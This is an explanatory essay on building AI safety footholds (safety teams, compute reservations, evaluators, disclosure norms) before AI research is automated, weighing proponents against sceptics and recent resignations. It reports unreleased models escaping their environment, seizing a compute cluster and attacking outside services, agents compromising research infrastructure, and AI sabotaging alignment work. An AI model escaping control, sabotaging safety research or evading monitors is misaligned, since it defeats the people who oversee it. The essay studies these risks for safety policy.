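# Institutional Footholds for AI Safety Built Before AI Research Is Automated

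## What an institutional foothold is and why timing matters

An institutional foothold for AI safety is a standing arrangement that gives safety work staff, computing power, access, authority or information before the need becomes urgent. Safety work here means research into keeping AI systems under control and harmless, and oversight of the companies that build them. A foothold can be inside a company that develops advanced AI, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) or Google DeepMind, or inside a government that oversees them. It has to outlast any single decision, so a team that can demand tests, see the results and stop launches is a foothold, but a company's decision to cancel one launch after a bad test result is not.

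Most footholds are of four kinds. A company safety team studies or reduces the risks of its employer's own models. Anthropic's alignment science team, for example, researches whether models pursue the aims their developers intended. A government testing institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, employs technical staff outside the companies to examine their models. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) listed similar bodies in Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Japan, France and the United States, whose institute has since changed its name. A compute pledge is a promise to reserve a stated amount or share of computing power ("compute") for safety work. In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Disclosure norms are shared habits of publishing safety-relevant information. The familiar example is the model card,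 which a company issues with a new model and which usually includes the model's scores on tests of risky abilities such as hacking.

These arrangements depend on one another. Compute helps safety only if there are researchers to use it, and an institute can test only the models that companies give it access to. Some arrangements are hybrids, such as the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems and staff. Another hybrid is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them.

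### Automated research, internal deployment and crunch time

Timing matters now because AI companies are changing how they do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, divides the work into six phases: deciding what to pursue, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code and work through tasks in many steps, now do much of the building and running. Automated AI research is the further stage at which agents do most AI research and development, while people direct or check the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says the trend could end in what the company calls recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Kaplan (2026),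 Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid reaching that point without human oversight.

The agents that automate AI research could also work on safety. Automated safety research is research on making AI safe, done mostly by AI agents, and OpenAI cites the prospect of it as one of its reasons for automating research. How much of it happens will depend on who directs the agents and who controls the chips they run on.

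Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. Stix and colleagues, writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, expected AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, because their own researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable they can automate. They thought some systems might never be released publicly.

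"Crunch time" is Ajeya Cotra's name for the period when AI greatly speeds up AI research but people can still control the AI. Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, described it in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Progress that would otherwise take ten years or more might then take a year or two, or even six months. Cotra thinks using AI labour for protection makes sense only if people notice this period approaching and it lasts at least six months to a year, and nobody knows whether it will last that long.

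### How much research AI agents do in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now both publish figures on this, though they measure different things. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

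People still direct much of the work. Over the preceding six months, OpenAI's researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the priorities, chose which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, published in November 2026, stressed how uneven the agents are. Overall, they finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running trained models).

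In September, Anthropic published three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. By the first measure, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The company had disclosed in June that its engineers shipped, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

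Whether AI agents already do "most" of the research depends on the measure. OpenAI passed the halfway mark in the summer of 2026 when measured by agents' hours of running time, while AI leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic. The share of work that AI leads is closer to what automated AI research means, because an agent can run all night on a task that a person chose, framed and later threw away. By that measure, the leading companies are well into the transition but have not completed it.

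The numbers are weaker evidence about the speed of progress. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its activity measures, because the tasks agents do worst will take up more of everyone's time and become the bottleneck. Outside OpenAI, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

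Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by several years. According to the think tank IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given estimates of 2028. A simple forecasting model from METR projects that AI agents will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If the company leaders are right, anyone who wants a foothold in place beforehand has one to two years to build it.

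### Why the date could matter

The companies use their best models internally before anyone outside sees them, and the danger can start during that internal use. In July 2026, as IFP recounts, several instances of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of their closed environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A model card, or any test run only before a public launch, would have come too late. To address this problem, Cotra had proposed that companies publish their highest internal test scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they had a product to release. A safety team with access from the first day of internal use, or an evaluator already working inside the company, does not have to wait for a launch either.

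Safety teams also need compute. It already limits how fast research can go, and OpenAI expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The leading companies ration it. In March 2026 OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora, saying it needed the chips for coding and business products and for an unreleased model, R&D World reported. Once agents do the research, compute also supplies labour. The heaviest tenth of users in OpenAI's research organisation each consume more than $7,000 of agent time a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A safety team of 20 people working at that rate for 250 days would need $35 million a year. Without that compute, the team would have no agents and would compete for attention with colleagues who each direct many.

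Companies also tend to reassign compute quickly if nobody has a prior claim on it. In August OpenAI restricted work on a model class called Astra because of possible hacking abilities. Over the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI concluded that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". It did not say how much went to safety. A team with a reserved share could have claimed some of the freed compute, but only if executives honoured the reservation. This evidence also covers only one week at one company.

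The usual argument is that rules and habits change more slowly than chip allocations. IFP worries that unprepared governments will respond crudely to a visible disaster, and gives the proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. Some people inside AI companies already want outside rules. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

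OpenAI's actions over the summer are partly evidence against the argument. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used for training, and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks. A company can evidently change its own rules quickly after an alarming incident. But the restrictions on Astra in August followed from a danger threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety framework it first published in 2023. Those restrictions were easier to justify because the company had defined in advance what would count as too dangerous. Preparation probably matters more for governments and outside evaluators, because they cannot simply order a company's systems shut off.

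Delay may do the most harm to efforts to get companies to disclose information. Cotra observed that companies do not treat test scores as secret but do guard the rate at which they find new algorithms, because rivals would learn from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) fits that pattern. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. As AI agents do more of the research, such details become more valuable to competitors, and a new norm of disclosing them becomes harder to establish. A norm set early is more likely to take hold, but it may lead companies to disclose the wrong thing or to disclose it at the wrong time. For example, a model card released with a product comes too late if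 the danger arose months earlier.

### How to tell whether a foothold lasted

An early foothold is useful only if it still works when it is needed. Erosion is the loss of a foothold's function, resources or authority, whether or not it keeps its name. Because the name is the easiest part to keep, anyone judging whether a foothold has survived has to check five things separately.

The name survives if the team, institute, pledge or norm still exists under its old title or that of an acknowledged successor. Staff means the number and seniority of the people who do the work. Resources are money, compute and access to models. For compute, both the amount and the safety share matter, where the safety share is the fraction of a company's AI labour or computing power that goes to safety work. Authority is the power to delay or change a decision, or at least to compel an answer, and the best evidence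 for it is that someone has used it. Output is what the foothold produces, such as tests, research or published reports, and it counts only if it arrives in time for someone to act on it.

Suppose that an AI company, an invented one, sets up a Model Safety Office in 2024. Two years later the office looks like this:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Model Safety Office | Model Safety Office | Yes |
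| Staff | 30 people; the head reports to the chief executive | 28 people; the head reports to a product manager | In number, less so in rank |
| Resources | 500 of the company's 10,000 chips (5%) | 500 of 100,000 chips (0.5%) | In amount, not in share |
| Authority | Can block internal use of a model until testing ends | Receives notice of internal use | No |
| Output | Six reports a year, each before internal use begins | Six reports a year, each about a month after | In number only |

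By 2026 the office could no longer stop anything, though nobody at this company had decided to weaken it. Researchers wanted each new model a few weeks sooner, the chips in the new data centre went to the teams that asked first, and a reorganisation moved the office's head down a level. The company could still truthfully tell a journalist that the office existed, had nearly all its staff and had never had any chips taken away.

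A foothold can also survive the closure of its team. If a company dissolves a team but moves its people, compute and veto power intact to another department, only the team's name is lost, and a headline about the closure would mislead readers.

Public evidence for the five parts is uneven. Anyone can check a team's name, and the press reports when well-known staff leave, but companies seldom publish how much compute a team gets or when it has overruled someone. Even a survey designed to fill these gaps may include few questions about the parts that are hardest to see. The company questionnaire in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and three on internal deployment. When there is no public evidence about a team's authority or resources, it is fairer to rate them "unknown"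 than "eroded".

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about how much footholds are worth. Supporters of building early think that having staff, compute and access in place by crunch time will let safety teams get AI labour that nobody could secure for them at short notice. Sceptics think that if a foothold depends on a company's goodwill, the company will abandon it under competitive pressure, which is when the foothold is needed. A third group favours commitments that companies can adjust as they learn, with common rules binding all competitors so that the adjustments don't all weaken safety.

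## The case for building footholds early

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems to help make later AI systems safe. But as Cotra pointed out in her February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the companies had not said what fraction of their AI labour they would put towards this when the time came. The case for building footholds early starts from that gap. Cotra made most of it piecemeal in the interview. Put together, it runs like this:

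1. There will be a period in which AI can do a great deal of safety research and people can still control it.
2. During that period, safety work will need a large share of the available AI labour.
3. A company with rivals close behind will not suddenly move a large share of its AI labour from improving AI to making it safe.
4. A company can enlarge an arrangement it already has more easily than it can create a big one in a hurry.
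5. So anyone who wants safety work to get that labour should build the arrangements beforehand.

### Will there be a usable window?

Cotra accepts that the plan fails if AI goes from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, because nobody would have time to redirect anything.

In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described a takeoff that would be extremely fast but still last about a year. He argued that once AI can do all the research at an AI company, software progress (every source of improvement except more computing power) might run ten times faster. That would fit ten years of progress into one, a jump roughly like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

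Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Davidson gave a toy example in which one AI worker spends three months writing three research papers. The results make it run twice as efficiently, so the same chips can now run two workers. Two workers can write six papers in the next three months, so progress speeds up if the next doubling takes fewer than six papers and slows down if it takes more. In data on image-recognition algorithms from the research group Epoch, the real figure was very slightly on the accelerating side, but Davidson warned that the data were noisy and might not apply to more general AI.

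Retraining also slows a takeoff. Davidson thought a company could cut a three-month training run to one month by accepting a somewhat smaller gain. If every large improvement has to wait for a run like that, a takeoff can't happen in days. However, many improvements, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, don't require training a model from scratch. Davidson and Houlden later modelled the process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, using the initial speed-up, the rate of diminishing returns, the distance to the limits of software and the difficulty of splitting research among many workers. Nobody can yet measure these quantities for AI that does all the research.

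The record so far looks more like a gradual start. At OpenAI and Anthropic, agents have taken over research tasks month by month. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, anticipated this in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal account of what an AI company must do to succeed at safety. He expected the period in which AI systems are useful researchers to arrive gradually and ambiguously, but thought it might end abruptly. A gradual start is awkward for planners because it gives them warning but no obvious day on which to act.

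Davidson tried to define such a day. He proposed that companies pause if they saw either of two warning signs before they had put protective measures in place. One was three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–2023 rate, in less than 18 months. The other was AI that could do a wide range of difficult AI research tasks by itself.

By some accounts, the automation of AI research is already under way. In March 2026 Cotra wrote that she had underestimated AI again, because her January predictions were already starting to come true. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, an introduction to a rebroadcast of her interview, concluded that crunch time was "arguably here now". If so, some of the time to build footholds beforehand has passed, though a foothold built while agents still lead only a quarter of the work may be early enough.

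### AI that is good at the wrong things

A long window would be useless if the AI systems available during it were very good at improving AI but poor at everything else. Cotra takes this possibility seriously and imagines narrow systems that make each new generation learn more efficiently until, almost by blind search, they find a method that produces a general superintelligence. In that case, people would know for months that crunch time had begun without having any AI that could help them.

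Cotra replies that much safety research closely resembles ordinary machine-learning research. Her friends who were getting large speed-ups from AI were safety researchers, working on subjects such as alignment and control (getting useful work from AI even if its aims are bad). In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem. And AI that is good at AI research could help train other AI for the tasks it does badly. But Cotra expects AI to be at a greater disadvantage in work further from coding, such as moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design, because it is harder to check quickly whether an answer is right.

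This answers the objection better for technical work than for other work. It also leaves open whether people can trust AI to do the work. An AI with bad aims would have reason to sabotage alignment research, and just as much reason to do poor work on defences against cyberattacks or engineered diseases. Checking everything it does would slow the work down, but checking too little may give it the power to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control techniques can get useful work out of early systems. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the view that current alignment is good enough for AI researchers to take over the job, and calls for better ways to turn computing power into progress on honesty, monitoring and the alignment of many agents at once.

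This is a reason to fund both the chips that run AI agents and people who can check the agents' work. A safety team that has thousands of agents but can't detect sabotage might be worse off than one that has fifty agents it understands.

### How much AI labour is enough

The largest figure is in the slides for Davidson's talk, *AI accelerating AI progress*. As an example, he proposes that a company commit to using more than twice as much inference compute on solving alignment as on improving capabilities, which would give alignment over two-thirds of the combined total. In the talk itself, he asked more loosely for "some kind of commitment" to put reducing risk first.

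A much smaller share might be enough. One commenter on the essay *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* considered a company that spends 5% of its resources on alignment both today and once it has human-level AI. The alignment workforce would grow more powerful as the problem grew harder, so it might keep pace. It could even gain ground on capabilities research, because some safety research is pure theory that needs almost no experiments, while a shortage of computing power could hold capabilities research back.

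The commenter did not think this guaranteed success, and nobody knows whether the necessary share is 5% or 65%. But the case for early footholds can still hold if the necessary share is low, as long as the actual share does not fall sharply when the total workforce grows enormously.

Cotra illustrates that collapse with a hypothetical company whose AI labour is equal to 100,000 very capable people, only 100 of whom (0.1%) work on safety. By today's standards 100 is a lot, since a commenter on *PSA*, a June 2026 post about how few people work on aligning superintelligence, estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work. But the 100 in Cotra's example would be trying to keep up with 99,900 others.

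### Why a company might never make the switch

Cotra thought the companies' plan was more likely to fail because they never made the big redirection of AI labour to safety work than because alignment turned out to be too hard. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her, had expected her to name the difficulty of alignment as the most likely cause. She expected the companies to be under tremendous pressure to stay ahead of competitors just when safety work most needed their AI labour, and to have customers willing to pay for that labour.

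*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* supports Cotra's view with evidence from the present. Most researchers at AI companies now work on capabilities. If it will make sense to put most human-level AI on alignment, it should make sense to put most human researchers on it today. A company could answer that current models are far from dangerous and that it will change course when they are closer. The essay argues that a rival will still be only a few months behind then, so the company will have the same reason to put capabilities first.

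In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Spare capacity also does not go to safety by default. Most of the chips freed from OpenAI's Astra experiments went to other models. The company's two-week training pause in July shows that abrupt changes are possible after an alarming incident, but giving up a large part of the research workforce for months while competitors keep theirs would be a far greater sacrifice.

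Wiblin raised the more mundane possibility that the company decides too slowly. If the window is short and nobody has planned for it, managers could spend most of it debating whether to redirect resources and to what. This can happen even if the company's leaders sincerely want to redirect them.

### Enlarging what already exists

Cotra hopes companies will gradually raise the share of internal inference compute that goes to safety as their AI improves, so that the last jump is smaller. She thinks they have a much better chance of doing this if they follow some kind of schedule. She would also like them to report honestly how they divide human labour, AI inference and fine-tuning between safety and capabilities. The compute measure that Anthropic now publishes is a step in that direction. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the chip-hours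 each job uses and publish totals that auditors can check.

Her own employer at the time was an example of why early preparation helps. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee would typically find a possible grant and persuade a manager, who would then persuade someone more senior, and so on through two to four layers. That worked for ordinary grants, but nobody would trust it for a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. If the organisation had to make such a decision during crunch time, it would first have to invent a way of making it. Wiblin could imagine himself dithering in that position, afraid of spending the money on a false alarm.

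Bowman's checklist is more detailed about what an AI company should have ready. It has three chapters, set before, during and after the arrival of AI that could replace a person in any remote job. Most of the work falls in the first chapter. The second is largely about "making the AI do our homework", which means relying on automated researchers to work out how to align much stronger systems. The third contains no tasks, because Bowman expects that in most possible worlds the company will have made its most important decisions by then.

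Several preparations in the first chapter are footholds, or parts of them:

- A team that stress-tests the company's safety claims and gives a second sign-off on important decisions. It has to stay close to the daily work without becoming part of it.
- Outside organisations trusted widely enough that a company would look suspicious if it avoided them. Bowman called this the most urgent safety need that Anthropic could not meet directly, because of the conflict of interest.
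- Research infrastructure that can adapt quickly. Companies probably won't trust AI with full power to modify their systems, so engineers' time will still be scarce when everything else speeds up.
- Plans for pausing, including how to survive the loss of revenue.

Work on tests of dangerous abilities must also start early. Bowman wanted companies to begin trying out tests for each level of risk well before their models reached that level, because developing a good test takes many attempts.

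Davidson wanted six protective measures in place before either of his warning signs appeared. One was the commitment on AI labour. The others were outside approval for high-stakes decisions, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model, safeguards against an AI corrupting its successors, better measurement of software progress, and a stated limit on how fast the company could safely advance. Outside approval would reassure each company that its rivals were not secretly racing ahead. No company can provide that reassurance alone, and it is hard to arrange during a race.

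Some footholds could be outside the companies. Cotra suggested that a charitable funder might buy its own chips, rent them out in normal times and switch them to safety work at crunch time. Owning the chips would spare the funder from paying a ruinous price for computing power when everyone wanted it. But the funder would still need a deal, probably made in advance, to run the latest models on its chips, and a company far ahead of its rivals might refuse to sell access at any price.

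The case for starting early is strong for things that take a long time to build, such as a trusted outside evaluator. It is weaker as support for the claim that an existing arrangement will grow. A team of 20 may not know how to use 5,000 agents, and a company can point to a small team as proof that it has safety covered. Bowman's own LeCun Test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would help here. A safety share that depends on one sympathetic executive would fail it, because a policy passes only if it would still work when the company gave it to someone who thought the risks were mostly nonsense.

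### What a standing share would be worth

Even a foothold that will probably fail can be worth building, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a company reserves 5% of its AI labour for safety before crunch time. If the reservation survives, 5,000 of Cotra's 100,000 human-equivalents work on safety. If it fails, the number falls back to 100. With a 30% chance of survival, the expected number is

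0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 100 = 1,570.

That is more than 15 times the number without the reservation. Both the 5% and the 30% are illustrative, not estimates. Changing the chance of survival gives:

| Chance that the 5% share survives | Expected human-equivalents on safety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 2% | 198 |
| 10% | 590 |
| 30% | 1,570 |
| 50% | 2,550 |
| 90% | 4,510 |

Each percentage point adds 49 human-equivalents, so even a 2% chance of survival nearly doubles the expected number.

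The calculation overstates the gain from the foothold by assuming that a company without a reservation would never redirect its AI labour. If that company has a 10% chance of moving 5% to safety anyway, its expected number is 590, and the gain from the foothold falls from 1,470 to 980. If there is also only a 50% chance of a usable window, the gain halves to 490.

It is too pessimistic in another respect, because a weakened foothold may still preserve some safety work. If the failed reservation still left 1% of labour on safety, the expected number would rise to 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 2,200.

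An average can also mislead. In the original example, the average is 1,570 workers, but safety research would actually get either 5,000 (a 30% chance) or 100 (a 70% chance). If it needs at least 2,000 to keep up, the foothold gives the company a 30% chance of having enough, so the company is still more likely than not to fall short. That chance makes the foothold worth building, but it is too low for the company to relax once the foothold exists.

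### Other uses for the effort

The people who could build footholds could do other work instead. Suppose that 20 of them spend two years, or 40 person-years, on the 5% reservation. If the window lasts a year, each percentage point they add to the chance of survival is worth 49 person-years of AI labour, so they need to add a little under one point to gain as much labour as they spend. But skilled people are scarce now, and early research may influence all the research that follows. If a year of their work today is worth ten years of AI labour later, they need to add about eight points. These figures are illustrative too, but they suggest that effort should go to arrangements where a few people can raise the chance of survival a lot.

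Cotra recommends working now on whatever AI will be worst placed to do during crunch time. Physical infrastructure takes a long time to build, and a new political idea can take years to become familiar enough for governments to use. AI may later do much technical research quickly and cheaply, but it can't retroactively give an outside evaluator five years to earn trust. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, similarly recommends starting early to design institutions for new areas of governance.

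The same effort could instead go toward slowing AI down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about one such proposal, Plan A, which would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. Cotra also wants more time, and would vote to stretch a one-year takeoff to ten years or longer if there were a clear sign that it was beginning. But she thinks people would still need to decide what to do with the extra years, and she would use AI for protective work. She also sees many options between putting all AI labour into further progress and putting in none.

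On that view, slowing down and building footholds support each other. In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan propose that any slowdown should move resources from the riskiest automated research to safety, society's defences and useful applications. A company without a safety team able to use those resources would find it easier to send them to products.

Bowman's plan adds to the competition between AI companies, and Cotra's answer does not remove this drawback. Bowman put staying close to the frontier of AI near the top of his list, subject to strict safety limits, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. Building a foothold inside a leading company therefore means, in part, helping that company compete, which makes redirection harder. Someone who thinks the race is the main danger could accept every figure in the worked example and still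 prefer to use the 40 person-years to slow the race.

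## The case that voluntary footholds fail under pressure

Sceptics of voluntary footholds agree with Cotra that competitive pressure will peak just when safety work most needs people and chips. She concludes that the footholds should be in place before then, while sceptics expect companies to abandon them under that pressure. A company that can set up a safety team, reserve compute for it or give outsiders access without anyone's permission can also reverse those decisions without permission.

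Automated research makes such promises harder to keep, because the chips a company lends to a safety team could instead run its research agents. Investors add to the pressure. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28, in the same summer as its training pause, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

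If the pressure peaks late, a good record in the quieter years can be a poor guide to whether footholds will last. Suppose a compute pledge has a 90% chance of surviving each ordinary year but only a 20% chance of surviving the year when automated research arrives. After five ordinary years, 59% of such pledges would still be in force. Extending that trend would predict 53% after a sixth year, but only about 12% would remain if automated research arrived that year. The numbers are invented, but they show how a sceptic can accept that most footholds have lasted so far and still expect most to fail.

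Sceptics add that footholds do harm even before they fail. A company can point to its safety staff when a customer, recruit or legislator asks whether anyone is managing the risks. People who might have campaigned for binding law spend their careers on the company's problems instead.

This last premise matters a lot to the argument, because failure alone would make a foothold useless, not harmful. In the earlier example of a reserved 5% of AI labour, a reservation that was certain to fail would only have wasted the effort spent building it. To conclude that safety staff should leave, a sceptic has to show that their presence does harm or that they could do more good elsewhere.

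### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found deep learning (the method behind today's AI), addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argues mainly that researchers who prioritize safety could do more good outside frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*).

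He wrote that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He thought the companies had given safety research a lower priority while pushing relentlessly towards self-improving AI. He accepted that their chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit incentives and competitors. But he rejected their arguments for racing, which were that the United States must get there before China, and that each company must get there before the others because only it will use the technology morally. Two weeks earlier, Bengio had said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

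In the letter, Bengio admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and that he told himself other people would find the fixes in time. A safety researcher who enjoys the job may be just as badly placed to judge whether it does any good.

Bengio offers these researchers other technical work. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He wrote that LawZero and similar organisations lack time and people. He therefore has an interest in the answer, though he is open about it. Unlike sceptics who want safety staff to leave to press for law, he doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, but he still presses for it himself. Days after the letter, Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio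 join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* on another open letter Bengio had signed, which also urged that AI breaches be made public.

Bengio conceded that those who stay have "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public does.

### What Coxon and Robinson said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, a month before Bengio's letter. According to *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. Coxon wrote in a series of posts that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get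 there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

"If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios (Mills, 2026). The Axios article, *Scoop*, also reported that he had given up his equity to leave, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who found his conscience after getting rich. He suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving AI models, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

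Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But the day before, Amodei had published an essay proposing that companies pace their progress without halting training. paddo took this to mean that Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger but disagreed about who should be in charge of it.

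Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Marcus, who rejects the extinction forecasts, still thinks Coxon can testify to what people at the two companies believe. That testimony supports the sceptics' premise about competition, but it is weaker evidence about footholds because Coxon did not work in one.

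David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He announced his resignation on October 3 in an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected to OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. He wanted protections more like those in nuclear power and aviation.

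*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices. He complained that a company sprinting from launch to launch could not take the necessary care. According to a rather sensational Chinese retelling, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, he had never met a colleague there with practical experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He also described a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the run by hand.

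OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring.

Robinson concluded that the push for safety had to come from outside the company. But 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, notes that he wanted a discussion that went deeper than particular rules or new laws, to the culture of the companies. A regulator could require a shutdown switch but would have more trouble making hurried staff careful.

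### Vanishing, powerless or harmful

People often cite resignations like these as proof that voluntary footholds fail. "Fail" can mean that footholds vanish, that they survive without power, or that they do harm by reassuring the public. These claims need different evidence, and the first and third partly conflict, because a safety team that collapses noisily is more likely to alarm the public than to reassure it. The public is most reassured by a team that keeps its name and staff but can't stop anything.

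To show that footholds vanish, a critic would need a full list of them, with the date each began, whether the company later ended it, and what pressure the company was under at the time. The list would include well-known failures, such as OpenAI's closure of its Superalignment team and Anthropic's removal of a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, which The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions. It would also include arrangements that get little coverage because they still work. A resignation would count only if the job ended when the person left. 新智元 reports that Robinson was advertising for a safety transparency editor on September 10, so his part of OpenAI was still hiring less than a month before he announced his departure.

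An outsider can tell whether safety staff or product managers have the authority only when the two disagree. The alarm that Robinson described is a useful case because training continued despite the warning. Someone did stop the run, which suggests that the authority existed but was slow to take effect.

As evidence against this case, Constantin reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Tests that can stop a major launch have some power, at least over public releases. Sceptics can answer that OpenAI still chose to act on the results. Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer, the newsletter that published Bengio's letter, that scrapping the model looked right but that OpenAI should not have been the one to decide. To show that the tests are powerless, a critic would have to find launches that went ahead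 despite similar results.

The claim about reassurance is the hardest to prove. It requires evidence that people know about a company's safety work, that they demand less regulation as a result, and that the regulation they would otherwise have won would have done more good than the safety work. A researcher could test part of this by describing an AI company to two groups, mentioning its safety team to only one, and comparing their support for a new law. Records of legislators citing company safety teams as a reason to vote against a bill would also be evidence.

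The events of September are mixed evidence. Anthropic used its safety work to reassure people in its statement to CBS. But Hubinger and Marks alarmed people, and reporters took notice because of their jobs. By the blogger paddo's count, Coxon's first post reached 169 million views in five days, compared with 6 million for the resignation of Jan Leike, a safety leader who left OpenAI in 2024. The blogger attributes the difference to the people still inside who confirmed what Coxon said. But the summer's AI break-ins had also made the public more receptive, and the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive interview with Coxon minutes before the posts appeared. The view counts therefore don't show how much the insiders contributed, but they are evidence against the idea that safety staff only ever make a company look better.

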